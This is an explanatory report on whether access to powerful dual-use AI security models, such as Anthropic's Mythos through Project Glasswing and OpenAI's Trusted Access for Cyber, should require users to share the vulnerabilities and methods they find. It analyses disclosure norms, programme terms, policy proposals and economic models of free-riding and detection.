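# Requiring users of powerful dual-use AI models to share what they find

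## What does it mean to make model access conditional on sharing?

A dual-use AI model is one whose abilities can be used for both protection and attack. The clearest current examples are in software security. Given a program's code, such a model can find a mistake that would let an outsider take over the machine, and can write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the mistake. The same results can help the program's owner fix the mistake or help a criminal use it. The Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' own industry body, acknowledged this overlap in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which says that firms must also weigh the benefits to defenders because many of these abilities are dual-use by nature.

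Some developers have responded with gated access, where they grant the model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users they have vetted. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026 with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations a model that had already found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

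*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the tradeoff in gating. A fully closed model is harder to misuse, but only the defenders the vendor chooses benefit from it. Open release speeds up defenders everywhere but also makes it easier for attackers to experiment. Vetted access lies in between and still excludes most defenders. Those defenders may not have long to prepare. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, describe gating as a way to gain time, and cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months.

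One way to use that time is to share what people learn from the model without giving more people access to it. A hospital without access cannot run the model, but it can install the fix for a flaw that someone with access used the model to find. Findings include such fixes and anything else learned with the model that others could use for protection, whether a method, a tool or a sign of an attack.

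### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Security researchers already have a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells the maintainer, the person or organisation responsible for fixing the software, and publishes later, usually after a fix or a fixed number of days. The routine grew out of a period when, according to Aspen Digital, some researchers published flaws immediately, some vendors denied them, and users suffered the consequences. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

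Suppose a bank with gated access runs the model on an open-source library that opens PDF files. The bank's loan application website uses the library, as do hospital record systems, tax software and office scanners from companies the bank has never dealt with. The model's output shows that a specially built PDF would let its sender run commands on any machine that opens it, and the bank's engineers confirm this.

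The engineers can make the bank's website safe the same day. They can fix the bank's copy of the code, which is open, or stop accepting PDFs for a while. Nobody outside the bank knows that the flaw exists. This is the first point at which the bank could stay silent. Silence would do it only a little harm, by leaving the flaw in its branch scanners, which contain the same library and which the bank cannot rewrite.

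If the bank does report the flaw, it has to decide how much to share. It could send only a two-line description, but steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration and a draft patch would save the maintainer, who may be a single volunteer, days of work. The maintainer then has to confirm the report, rank it against others, and write and test a fix. This can take weeks, during which the bank can answer the maintainer's questions or ignore them. Many reports wait a long time at this stage. Anthropic (2026), which scans open-source software itself, had disclosed 5,087 flaws to projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629.

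Meanwhile the library's other users remain exposed, and the bank could warn them directly. CERT/CC's diagram of the process includes this path from the reporter to the "deployer", its term for whoever has to install the fix or take some other protective step. A hospital that hears early can block PDFs from outside. But every additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw might leak it, so the bank has a legitimate reason to keep quiet at this point as well as self-interested ones.

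Once a patch exists, the maintainer announces it, and the bank decides whether to publish how the flaw works and how to tell whether somebody has already used it. Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, have both given maintainers 90 days before publication, but in November 2026 both announced shorter limits. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) cuts Project Zero's limit to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's limit in January 2027 to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Both mainly argue that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so the flaw may no longer stay secret for three months as it once did. The bank's silence also becomes riskier for everyone else, since the next finder is increasingly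 likely to be an attacker.

The two organisations disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Anthropic will hold back full technical details for 30 days so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich abolished Project Zero's separate 30-day pause, arguing that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the pause gives users a false sense of secrecy. So if the bank withheld details for a month after the patch, specialists would disagree about whether it was being careful or merely unhelpful.

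The patch still protects nobody until people install it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described an early part of this delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the library has a fix but the maker of the scanner has not yet built it into the scanner's software. During the delay, the bank could tell its suppliers which products need the update. It could also share the addresses from which it has seen attempted attacks, or explain how it got the model to find the flaw so that others can check similar libraries. Few people would notice if the bank shared none of this information.

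### The parts of a sharing obligation

A sharing obligation is a condition of access that requires the user to pass on specified findings to specified recipients by a set time. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* gives a general method for breaking such statements into parts, and Watkins and Westphal's *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (2015) explains it with everyday examples. A full rule has five components: the people it covers; a "may", "must" or "must not"; an act; the conditions under which it applies; and an "or else", the penalty for breaking it. For example, a requirement that villagers keep their animals from trampling the irrigation channels or pay a fine is a rule. A requirement that anyone who uses the office microwave clean up afterwards is only a norm if it carries no penalty.

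Making model access conditional on sharing leaves six things to settle: who must share their findings, what they must share, with whom, by when, with what exceptions, and what happens if they don't comply.

Drafting choices that seem small matter a good deal. If the duty to share covers only confirmed flaws, deadlines start when one of the bank's engineers confirms a flaw, so the bank can postpone them all by leaving the model's candidates unchecked. Extending the duty to everything the model flags would prevent this but overwhelm maintainers with false alarms. Deciding who should be told is just as difficult. Telling only the maintainer leaves the hospital uninformed until the patch comes out, but a duty to tell all other participants means more people know about an unpatched flaw.

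*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* specifies most of these parts for flaws that Anthropic finds itself. Besides the 30-day and 45-day limits, Anthropic aims for seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. But the policy doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic's customers find, and its deadlines are only aims. It also contains no penalty, which makes it a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's terms, though a very detailed one. Access terms could likewise be precise without being enforceable, or the reverse.

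On Ostrom's account, as Watkins and Westphal relay it, an "or else" needs more than a threat. It also needs another rule or norm that backs the sanction, and a provision for monitoring. In the bank's case, someone must have the power to cut off its access, and someone must be able to notice that the PDF flaw went unreported.

People use "sharing" to mean at least four different arrangements, which the parts above distinguish. The table applies each arrangement to the bank and its flaw.

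| Arrangement | The bank's position | If the bank stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sharing | It must not pass the flaw on to outsiders | It has complied |
| Permission to share | It may tell whom it likes, when it likes | Nothing follows |
| Best-efforts clause | It has promised to share as far as it is able, with no fixed minimum | It can plead that it was not able, and there is no penalty |
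| Enforceable duty | It must send specified findings to specified recipients by a set date | It loses access or pays some other penalty fixed in advance |

Actual terms can mix these. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able", which is a best-efforts clause. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that a nondisclosure agreement kept findings inside the programme until May 2026, which amounted to a ban on sharing with outsiders. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic then let partners pass on findings, tools, best practices or code at their own discretion. That moved partners from a ban to permission, which is still two steps short of an enforceable duty.

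Some proposals go further. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, want early access to come with responsibilities including "timely sharing of lessons learned", under a framework with predefined consequences. They do not specify how soon "timely" is, which lessons count, or whether participants would face consequences for failing to share or only for misusing the model. Without those details, a participant could not tell whether it was in breach.

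### Four kinds of finding

The bank's PDF flaw is in other people's software, so the bank cannot ship the fix to the library's other users. Most of the benefit of reporting the flaw goes to strangers, but the bank has one selfish reason to report it, because it wants its own suppliers to update their products.

A flaw in the user's own product is different because the user is both finder and maintainer. A firm that makes scanner software has a strong reason to repair its own code but less reason to disclose the flaw. It can include the repair in a routine update without mentioning security. Customers who do not know that the update is urgent may put it off, and competitors who have made the same mistake do not learn to look for it.

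Threat indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address or a file fingerprint, which other organisations can block. They are easy to copy, and a recipient can use them without knowing anything about the sender's systems. They go out of date as attackers move to new addresses, so an indicator that arrives a month late may be useless. Organisations that hold back indicators usually do so because sharing one implies that somebody attacked them and perhaps got in.

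Methods and tools are the most reusable findings. They include the instructions and test set-up the bank used to get the model to find the PDF flaw. They also include what NIST (2017), the US standards agency, calls tool configurations, which are recommended settings for software that collects and analyses information about threats. A good method for finding flaws in one library will probably work on many others, so a security company may regard it as a commercial advantage, and an attacker would value it more than any single flaw. Methods also have no natural deadline for sharing, because withholding one doesn't cause visible damage on any particular day.

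A duty simply to "share findings" would treat all of these alike. The bank could satisfy it by regularly sending indicators, which takes little effort, without ever disclosing a method.

### Free-riding and underreporting

Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) observe in NIST's guide to exchanging threat information that organisations that share can improve the security of others as well as their own. This benefit to others is the point of sharing, but it also makes free-riding possible, where an organisation benefits from what others share while contributing little or nothing. If ten banks have the model and all use the PDF library, each would like the other nine to do the checking and reporting.

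The complaint of free-riding applies to participants who have access to the model and could contribute, not to everyone who receives more than they give. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's named launch partners, so smaller banks depended on what it and others with access chose to pass on. Some of that sharing was happening by May 2026, according to the Reuters reporting in PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*. A community bank that takes a warning and sends nothing back has no such model to search with, and it is the kind of organisation that sharing is supposed to help.

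Underreporting means sharing fewer, later or less useful findings than the obligation requires, so the obligation must be definite enough to fall short of. If a bank is merely permitted to share, it may be free-riding when it stays silent, but it isn't underreporting, because it owes nothing. Under a best-efforts clause, an outsider could hardly ever show that the bank had underreported. An enforceable duty makes it possible to define a shortfall, but also gives the bank a reason to disguise one. For instance, the bank might report the PDF flaw on the last permitted day and leave out the draft patch its engineers wrote in the first week.

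Attaching a sharing obligation to gated access could improve collective security, or it could mainly produce free-riding and underreporting. Counting reports will not show which, because disclosure can also help attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes defenders and attackers as racing to find the same flaws, with each disclosure informing both sides. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can increase attackers' advantage when the people running the software cannot protect themselves. Security improves only if organisations such as the hospital become harder to attack sooner than they otherwise would have.

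Many finders already follow coordinated disclosure without an access contract that requires it, and firms in many industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are membership bodies set up for this purpose. A duty to share therefore has to be judged by how much sharing it adds to what would happen anyway, minus any sharing it turns into late, thin or padded reports.

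## What do current access programmes ask their users to share?

Anthropic and OpenAI run the two best-known gated programmes for security work, and neither publicly requires users to share what they find. Both ask for proof of identity, tight control of accounts and, in many cases, consent to monitoring. Anthropic at first encouraged partners to share findings with each other but restricted sharing with outsiders, and now lets each partner decide. OpenAI has said little more than that it would like users to share their findings.

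### Project Glasswing, April to June 2026

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under one clause of the announcement, partners would share "information and best practices with each other" as far as they were able. The clause set no deadline or minimum, and "information" could cover almost anything. The bank with the PDF flaw, for example, could have told the other partners how it set up its scans without mentioning the flaw.

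Strictly speaking, the clause doesn't bind anyone, because it is Anthropic's statement to the public about how other companies will behave. The partners were bound by the agreements they signed, which favoured confidentiality. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*, said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that partners had asked for confidentiality protections at the outset and the signed agreements included them. So what American Banker called a nondisclosure agreement was apparently a set of terms inside broader contracts. The partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers, according to Quartz.

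Anthropic's public statements don't make clear how far this confidentiality reached. Anthropic had given the 40-odd additional organisations access so that they could secure open-source systems as well as their own code, and it is hard to secure somebody else's library without telling the maintainer what is wrong with it. Either the agreements allowed ordinary reports to maintainers, or they hindered part of the programme's purpose.

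Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing mentions no contractual obligation to share findings, though some descriptions of the programme say partners have one. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* makes the weaker claim that partners passed findings "upward to Anthropic itself" before May. Partners did pass some information to Anthropic, which has published totals of the flaws they found. But a partner can report a total without describing any of the flaws, and the announcement doesn't require even that. The signed agreements are private and could contain a reporting clause, but the details Anthropic has disclosed are about keeping findings confidential.

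In May 2026 Anthropic loosened these terms. Partners could now say publicly that they belonged to Glasswing, and could share information with security teams elsewhere, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. The Next Web reported that the only requirement was to follow responsible-disclosure norms. Those norms govern how a partner shares, so a partner that shares nothing still meets the requirement.

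Tech Brew pointed out that 90-day disclosure periods had already begun, so the old confidentiality terms would soon have conflicted with ordinary practice. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House commission on AI, also pressed Anthropic to change them, writing to its chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". According to Quartz, he encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take a similar approach. He wanted partners to be free to warn others but did not call for requiring them to do so.

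Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. These organisations did not yet have access, so Anthropic could have made sharing a condition of it. The condition it announced was that each organisation meet its security requirements. Anthropic also wrote that the first members had begun sharing information and best practices with other partners within weeks. The best-efforts clause may therefore have had some effect, though Anthropic gave no examples and did not say how much was shared, and security teams at large firms often share information anyway.

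### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Until then, Anthropic had used the program to give vetted professionals fewer interruptions on its Opus and Sonnet models. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, the model Glasswing partners had been using.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, and allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government, and Glasswing members move into it without new approval for current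 models.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Even for Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. The upper tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Users must also let Anthropic retain data to watch for misuse, unless they have an exemption.

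Sharing findings is not among these conditions. Anthropic mentions coordinated disclosure as something that approved users may do on their own initiative. Applicants also accept separate programme terms in an online portal, so the public description is not the whole contract. But that description covers details as small as the age of a password, so it would be odd for Anthropic to leave out a duty to share findings, which applicants would have to plan and staff for.

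Existing members may be under two sets of terms at once. Anthropic told them that the models they already used would keep working under their existing terms, while the new tiers would cover newer models. A Glasswing partner could therefore have the explicit permission of May 2026 for its older model and rely on the programme's general rules for Mythos 5.1.

The programme already has much of what it would need to back a rule with a penalty, which Ostrom calls the "or else". Anthropic knows who the users are, keeps records of what they do, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm can lose access for using the model to serve customers without approval, but the published conditions don't require it to tell anyone if it finds a flaw in hospital record software. To add a duty to share, Anthropic would have to write a new rule and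 work out how to detect users who withhold findings, but it could use the existing penalty.

Past sharing can help an applicant gain access. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and an in-house team can cite published research or conference talks in its application. But these serve to prove competence, and other evidence works equally well. For example, a firm with the right testing accreditation can qualify without ever having published a flaw.

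### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Neither the announcement of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, which started in February 2026, nor the announcement of its expansion on 14 April requires users to share what they find. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) held users to OpenAI's ordinary usage policies and terms, and listed stealing data, making malware and testing systems without authorisation among the behaviour the company meant to prevent. The expansion was to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those willing to go through further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security requests. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that customers who wanted the company to keep no record of their use might face limits.

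Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it wanted participants to "share what they discover" and help turn new insights into stronger protection for everyone. It didn't specify whom they should share with, by when, or what would happen if they didn't. This is even weaker than Glasswing's best-efforts clause, because OpenAI only said what it wanted and participants promised nothing. Of the four arrangements, it fits best under permission, with a request attached.

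Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were on both companies' lists that April. For a few weeks, these firms had one model whose developer hoped they would publish their discoveries and another that came with an agreement to keep findings inside the programme. Whether a firm was free to discuss a particular flaw might have depended on which model its engineers had used to find it.

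By August OpenAI was focusing on a different way to spread the benefits. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which security companies and consultancies use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf. Customers get the results without using the model themselves. The safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight. Anthropic made a similar move that month. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk than one who can give the model instructions.

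Selling results in this way protects many organisations without asking anyone to share, but mostly those that pay. A hospital that can't afford the service still needs somebody to report the PDF flaw to the library's maintainer. Service work also makes a sharing duty harder to write. When a consultancy finds a flaw in a client's system, the client will usually expect secrecy, so the duty would have to specify whose finding it is. If the flaw is in a library that thousands of others use, the client's wish for secrecy conflicts with the public's need for a fix.

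### Google, Microsoft and the US government

Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, so this section treats them mainly as users of another company's model. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, named a third initiative alongside Glasswing and Trusted Access in *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026). This was the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme for making its own products and operations safer. It doesn't give outsiders access to a model, so it has no access terms to compare.

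Under the US government's framework, the developer hands over a model and the government is the user. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A sharing obligation would have to require the government, or any defenders it gave access to, to pass on what they found. The government has not made public whether the framework contains such an obligation. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not give out details.

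A month would be short for this purpose anyway. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, thinks thirty days may be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not for defenders to build up the ability to respond, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*. If she is right, much of the sharing would continue after the model's release, and a duty that ended with early access would not cover it.

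The table places each set of terms among the four arrangements.

| Terms | What they provide on sharing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing announcement, April 2026 | Partners share information and best practices with each other as far as they are able | Best-efforts clause, limited to partners |
| Glasswing agreements before May 2026 | Findings stay inside the programme | Ban on sharing with outsiders |
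| Glasswing from May 2026 | Partners may share with almost anyone, following disclosure norms | Permission |
| Cyber Verification Program, October 2026 | Users may do coordinated disclosure; no duty among the published conditions | Permission |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 | OpenAI wants participants to share what they discover | Permission, with a request |
| US framework, June 2026 | Details not public | Unknown |

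### What the developers owe in return

The firmest promise in any of these programmes is one that a developer made about itself. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, including the fixes and improvements it could disclose. It did not ask its partners for a commitment with both an audience and a deadline. Anthropic also promised to work with security organisations on recommendations for how disclosure, patching and related practices should change.

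Developers otherwise offer mostly money and tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In August the company added a $35 million credit fund for securing open-source software. It also offers trusted security teams, on request, the tools it built to help partners find flaws faster. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits, and early recipients include the security firms Socket and Trail of Bits. Its announcements about Trusted Access contain nothing equivalent to Anthropic's 90-day report.

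These subsidies give partners free use of an expensive model, and a developer could ask for findings in exchange. At present, Glasswing's credits pay for a partner's scan whether or not the partner shares the result. The open-source grants differ because a patch to public code is available to everyone who uses that code. A developer can therefore get some findings shared by choosing what to fund, without requiring anyone to share them. This helps with the bank's PDF library, but not with flaws in proprietary products or with methods that a firm would rather keep to itself.

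### Proposals for firmer duties

The four Comcast employees writing for Aspen Digital object to leaving access to each developer's private judgement. They want public rules, called Responsible Advanced Access, covering who is eligible, what participants must do, how access widens, who coordinates and who defines the rules. Participants would coordinate with peers "through existing information sharing regimes". This identifies at least a class of recipients, presumably including the ISACs, and avoids the need to build a new channel. The employees think existing government advisory committees and industry councils could convene the system without new licensing. They also raise the question of cost, and suggest legal protections and public funding of the kind that eventually supported vulnerability disclosure.

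The proposal is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a comparison that only partly supports a strict duty to share. According to the proposal, disclosure spread because researchers and vendors worked out predictable rules, which standards bodies then wrote down and which brought researchers legal protection. The threat of losing a tool was not the main reason finders reported. This history is good evidence that clear public norms can change behaviour, but much weaker evidence about the effects of making sharing a condition of access. Comcast also has a stake, since a large network operator would be a strong candidate for early access under rules based on public risk.

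A proposal from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, comes closer to setting a deadline. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), produced with support from Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It suggests that their contracts set a number of hours within which they must tell the developer about any dual-use ability they find. It pairs this requirement with liability waivers or safe harbours for good-faith research, so that evaluators don't get into trouble for finding something alarming.

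This clause requires a specific act, specifies a recipient and sets a deadline, although each contract would have to fill in the number of hours and the clause carries no penalty. But it covers facts about the model. If an evaluator learns that a model can build working ransomware, they tell the developer, who can then restrict the model. The bank's PDF flaw is a fact about somebody else's software, and reporting it to the model's developer would not help the hospital unless the developer passed it on. A developer such as Google might well welcome this kind of duty, since developers receive the information. It still makes sense for evaluators to report to the developer, because the developer can change the model.

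Hurel and colleagues also want companies to share information about security incidents that arise from giving outsiders access. They cite as one precedent the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist material online. They would agree on what to share before choosing the platform and participants, and have not yet set recipients or dates for the sharing.

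Designs for differential access, the strategy of giving defenders capable models before attackers, predate Glasswing and mostly ask users to accept security measures and oversight. In one scheme, authorised researchers who accepted identity checks and closer logging could ask a model for working exploits that it would refuse to write for others. In another, developers would convene a small group of especially important defenders to try out new abilities quickly. Logging shows the developer how people use the model and could even reveal a flaw as soon as the user sees it, but that alone would not warn the software's maintainer or a hospital that runs it.

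In *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, launched on 9 September, BSA (2026) proposes a voluntary partnership between government and industry to decide who gets early access to exceptionally capable models. The partnership would consider whether an applicant follows recognised practice in disclosing flaws, has experience of coordinating fixes with software makers and open-source communities, and would probably benefit others by having access. An organisation that had always kept its findings to itself would presumably do badly on these tests. But the framework does not require participants to share findings once admitted, and it sets no recipients, deadlines or penalties. Most of its procedural commitments apply to the partnership, which should explain its criteria, give reasons for refusing an applicant and say how long the early phase will last.

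BSA wants the partnership to help "coordinate and deduplicate" the discovery and repair of flaws, so that ten banks do not all spend a week on the same PDF library. That can work only if each bank tells someone what it has found before the patch comes out, which is more sharing than the framework requires.

Entry criteria could still influence behaviour after entry if users have to win access again. BSA expects a model to leave the scheme once comparable ones become widely available, and new models will presumably require new decisions about who gets early access. A bank that wanted early access to the next model would then have a reason to report the PDF flaw it found with this one. The incentive would work only if the partnership kept track of who had reported what and a bank with a poor record stood a real chance of being refused. Refusing a large bank would be difficult under BSA's other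 criteria, which favour organisations that secure critical infrastructure and that many people rely on.

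## Why would an organisation hold back what it finds?

An organisation that reports a flaw bears the burden of reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. This alone can keep a well-meaning firm quiet. Making access to the AI model conditional on sharing gives firms a reason to report, but only if the developer has a fair chance of noticing a hidden finding and losing access would hurt the firm. A strict duty to share can also make some searches not worth starting, and it can deter firms that expect to find a lot from using the model.

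### Who pays and who benefits

Reporting the flaw in the PDF library takes time from the bank's engineers and lawyers, and a leak before the patch would endanger the bank's own branch scanners. The library's other users would get the patch without doing any of this work.

A published patch is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can stop others from using it. Free-riding tends to leave such goods in short supply.

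In a simple model from *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016), each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that shares, and loses a fixed amount if it shares itself. Suppose ten banks have the AI model, each bank's report is worth $40,000 to each of the other nine, and reporting costs the sender a net $150,000. If all ten share, each receives $360,000 and ends up $210,000 ahead. But a bank that stays silent while the others share keeps the whole $360,000. In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each bank is $150,000 better off staying silent whatever the others do, so all ten stay silent and gain nothing.

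In a second version, the reports overlap, so each extra one adds less. This is probably what happens when banks run the same AI model on the same libraries. If nine banks have already reported the PDF flaw, the tenth spends $150,000 to tell the others what they already know, so universal sharing is not always best even for the group. Both versions count only the gains to firms inside the agreement. Including the hospitals' gains would greatly strengthen the public case for sharing, but it would not give any bank more reason to share.

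The $150,000 could cover the costs that Naghizadeh and Liu list: staff time, damage to reputation, a fall in the share price and lost business. They also note that a firm may profit if attackers hit a competitor that it failed to warn. Some of these costs are small for the PDF flaw, which is somebody else's mistake, but larger for a flaw in the firm's own product.

An organisation may also worry that the recipient will not keep its findings secure. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT/CC. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut ties with CERT/CC, claiming that CERT/CC had passed its findings to third parties who might be competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public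 mailing list. A firm that must send unpatched flaws to an AI developer, or to nine rivals, would have the same worry.

Firms may withhold information even when passing it on costs nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In their simplest case, knowledge from the partner replaces the firm's own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million on its own, and a rule makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends about $6.7 million, gets the equivalent of $3.3 million from its partner, and is as safe as before for two-thirds of the money. Yet if the firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is no sharing, because a firm that shares more lets its partner spend less and so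 gets less knowledge back.

Gordon and colleagues proved that enforced sharing always lowers the two firms' total costs, provided enforcement is free, but it does not always make them safer. In one of their numerical examples, the firm cuts its security spending so much that the shared knowledge does not make up for it, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses, but its customers might not, because the calculation leaves out their losses.

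Gal-Or and Ghose are more hopeful because they include customers' reactions. In their analysis, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing risks leaks, but it also reassures customers, who become willing to pay more for both firms' products, so the firms face less pressure to cut prices. The firms therefore share some information even without a duty to do so. Larger firms share more and, surprisingly, so do closer competitors, because they gain most from the reduced pressure on prices. When one firm shares more, the other also shares and invests more.

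This result depends heavily on how customers behave. If sharing reduces demand on balance, the firms share nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that leaks cost firms little when they share almost nothing and a great deal when they share everything, which is why they always find some sharing but never full sharing. For the bank, the customer effect is probably weak. People do not choose a bank based on whether it reported a flaw in a PDF library, and they usually could not find out. The result fits a security company better, because its customers may see a published finding as proof of skill.

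### Turning access into a club good

A club good is one that many people can use at once but from which the owner can exclude them, as a gym excludes people who haven't paid. Access to a dual-use model is close to this. Patches are a public good, because nobody can stop a bank that reports nothing from installing a patch that another bank's report made possible. A sharing obligation ties the two together by letting the developer cut off organisations that use the model to look for flaws but don't help to supply patches.

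A programme could offer a second club good by letting only members who contribute exchange findings early, before any patch exists. However, keeping more of the valuable information within the club would make the hospital wait longer for it. Using access to the AI model as the reward avoids much of this conflict, because the developer can deny access to a bank that doesn't share its findings without withholding any warnings.

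Free-riders are also simpler to punish when a developer controls access to the model. In an ordinary exchange among equals, the members would have to punish a free-rider themselves, perhaps by withholding their own reports, which would hurt everybody. A developer can withdraw that one user's access without disrupting the exchange for the others.

### How likely must detection be?

The bank compares what sharing costs with what concealment might cost. It shares when

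*c* − *b* ≤ *p* × *V*

where *c* is the cost of disclosing the finding, *b* is the benefit that disclosure brings to the bank itself, such as updated scanners, *p* is the chance that the developer detects concealment, and *V* is the value of the access the bank would then lose.

Suppose, to use made-up but plausible figures, that disclosing a finding costs the bank $200,000 and brings it $50,000, a net cost of $150,000. If the developer notices that the bank has hidden a finding, the bank loses a year's access, worth $4 million. The bank then does better to share if the developer would notice more than 3.75% of hidden findings ($150,000 divided by $4 million), or about one in 27.

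The $4 million figure is hard to check. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing averages less than $2 million per organisation, but that average reflects the price of using the model, and a user could value access at much more or much less.

The low threshold of 3.75% assumes that the developer always acts on what it detects. It might not, because cutting off a bank means losing a paying customer and leaving an important institution less able to defend itself. If the developer acts in only one case out of four, the detection rate has to reach 15%.

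It also assumes that the developer never accuses an honest user. The bank might report everything and still come under suspicion, for instance if another firm finds a flaw that the bank's engineers saw in the model's output and dismissed as a false alarm. The incentive to report depends on the gap between the share of concealers caught and the share of honest users wrongly punished, so if honest users face a 2% chance of wrongly losing access, the developer must catch 5.75% of concealers to have the same effect.

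Naghizadeh and Liu analyse this gap for firms that deal with each other repeatedly. They imagine a monitor, such as a government body or research group, that publishes an imperfect judgement on whether each firm is sharing honestly. In their two-firm example, when the monitor suspects only one firm, the agreement shifts some of that firm's future gains to the other. The shift must equal the cost of sharing divided by the difference between the monitor's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. If sharing costs $150,000 and the monitor catches 90% of concealers but wrongly accuses 10% of honest firms, the shift must be $187,500. If those rates are 60% and 40%, it must be $750,000, and honest firms will lose that sum fairly often.

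Naghizadeh and Liu's main result is that firms that deal with each other repeatedly can reach near-complete sharing even with an imperfect monitor, as long as they care enough about the future. Firms don't need the monitor if there are more than two of them and they can tell each other whom they suspect. But Naghizadeh and Liu assume that monitoring is free and that it catches more than half of those who conceal, and they don't work out how patient the firms must be. They also don't show that any actual group of AI users would share under these conditions.

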